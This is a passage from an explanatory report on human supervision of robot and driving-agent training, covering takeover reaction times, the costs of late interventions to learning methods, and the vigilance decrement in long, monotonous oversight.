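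At 50 km/h, a car travels about 38 metres in 2.72 seconds and 16 metres in 1.14 seconds. A robot arm that moves 1 cm per action and takes ten actions per second would travel 27 cm or 11 cm in the same times. Averages also understate the problem, because some drivers take much longer than the rest. Mean times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

After drivers first touch the controls in a takeover, they still need time to regain control. Across the 540 takeovers recorded in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took more than 21 seconds to regain control after reacting.

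These figures do not apply directly to robot training. Drivers in such studies may be watching a video when the car alerts them, while a robot's supervisor is already watching the robot and may have a hand on the controller. But the supervisor usually gets no alert and has to notice the danger first.

An alert helps only if it comes early enough. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signaled the driver to take over about half a second before leaving their lane. An agent that asks a mentor for help would have to do so several seconds before trouble, or have a safe way to stop and wait. But according to Liang and colleagues, drivers may mistake a request that comes too early for a false alarm and ignore it.

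Supervisors sometimes intervene late, in some cases on purpose. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), human experts supervised a car in a simple driving simulator. Some noticed a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Others reacted too slowly, and some took control when a crash was already unavoidable.

An agent also learns less when a person intervenes late. If a person grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the agent may learn to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues tested this separately with a simulated expert and humanoid body. They gave three learners the same amount of correction data but varied how late the corrections came. The learner corrected latest earned about 20% less reward than the one corrected earliest and failed about three times as often.

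Delays are especially harmful to methods that treat a supervisor's decision not to intervene as approval. One such method, EIL, learned to treat states as good unless they came shortly before a takeover. On a simulated motorway, its car crashed or left the road in every test, while ordinary imitation of the corrections failed in 85% of tests.

Zhu and colleagues' own method reduced this to 34% by asking the experts to rate how late each intervention was, from 1 to 4, and using the ratings to infer which earlier actions had probably been mistakes. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout, where failures fell from 36% to 24%, and at a junction, where they fell from 45% to 40%. These failure rates were measured after training, so the ratings would not have prevented the crashes that happened while the experts were supervising.

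A human takeover that comes too late to prevent harm can still provide useful data. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording an intervention's different roles separately, because a single intervention might otherwise be counted as a safety measure, training data and evidence of autonomy at once.

### Staying alert when little happens

Supervising a robot becomes more monotonous as the robot improves. Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention the *vigilance decrement*. Research on it began in the 1940s with radar operators, who had to watch for rare signals. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens within the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off. Long, undemanding tasks with rare events make the decrement worse.

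Even a modest decline in detection can greatly increase the number of dangerous events a supervisor misses. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of monotonous work. If a supervisor initially notices 95 of every 100 dangerous events, a 15% fall would reduce that to about 81, and missed events would almost quadruple, from 5 to about 19.

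These findings do not come from people supervising robots in training, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. An operator who corrects a robot arm every few seconds has more to do than someone watching a radar screen, and may stay more alert. But HIL-SERL usually trains for 1 to 2.5 hours, and Saunders and colleagues' overseers watched video games for more than four hours, so most of the supervision in both cases comes after the first 15 minutes.

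People also differ in how well they intervene. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the most important predictor of whether a driver took over successfully, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Drivers who were better at holding back a response had a higher risk of collision, so this ability may be a disadvantage when a person has to stop a machine.

Reducing takeovers saves labour but may make the remaining ones less reliable. In Lin, Deng and colleagues' study, for example, the operator controlled under 1% of training steps and so had little to do between takeovers. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists rare critical events and too little stimulation among the causes of lapses, and notes that drivers in this condition tend to turn to other activities. Zhu and colleagues write that supervisors may also trust a policy more as it improves,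 and so wait longer before correcting it.
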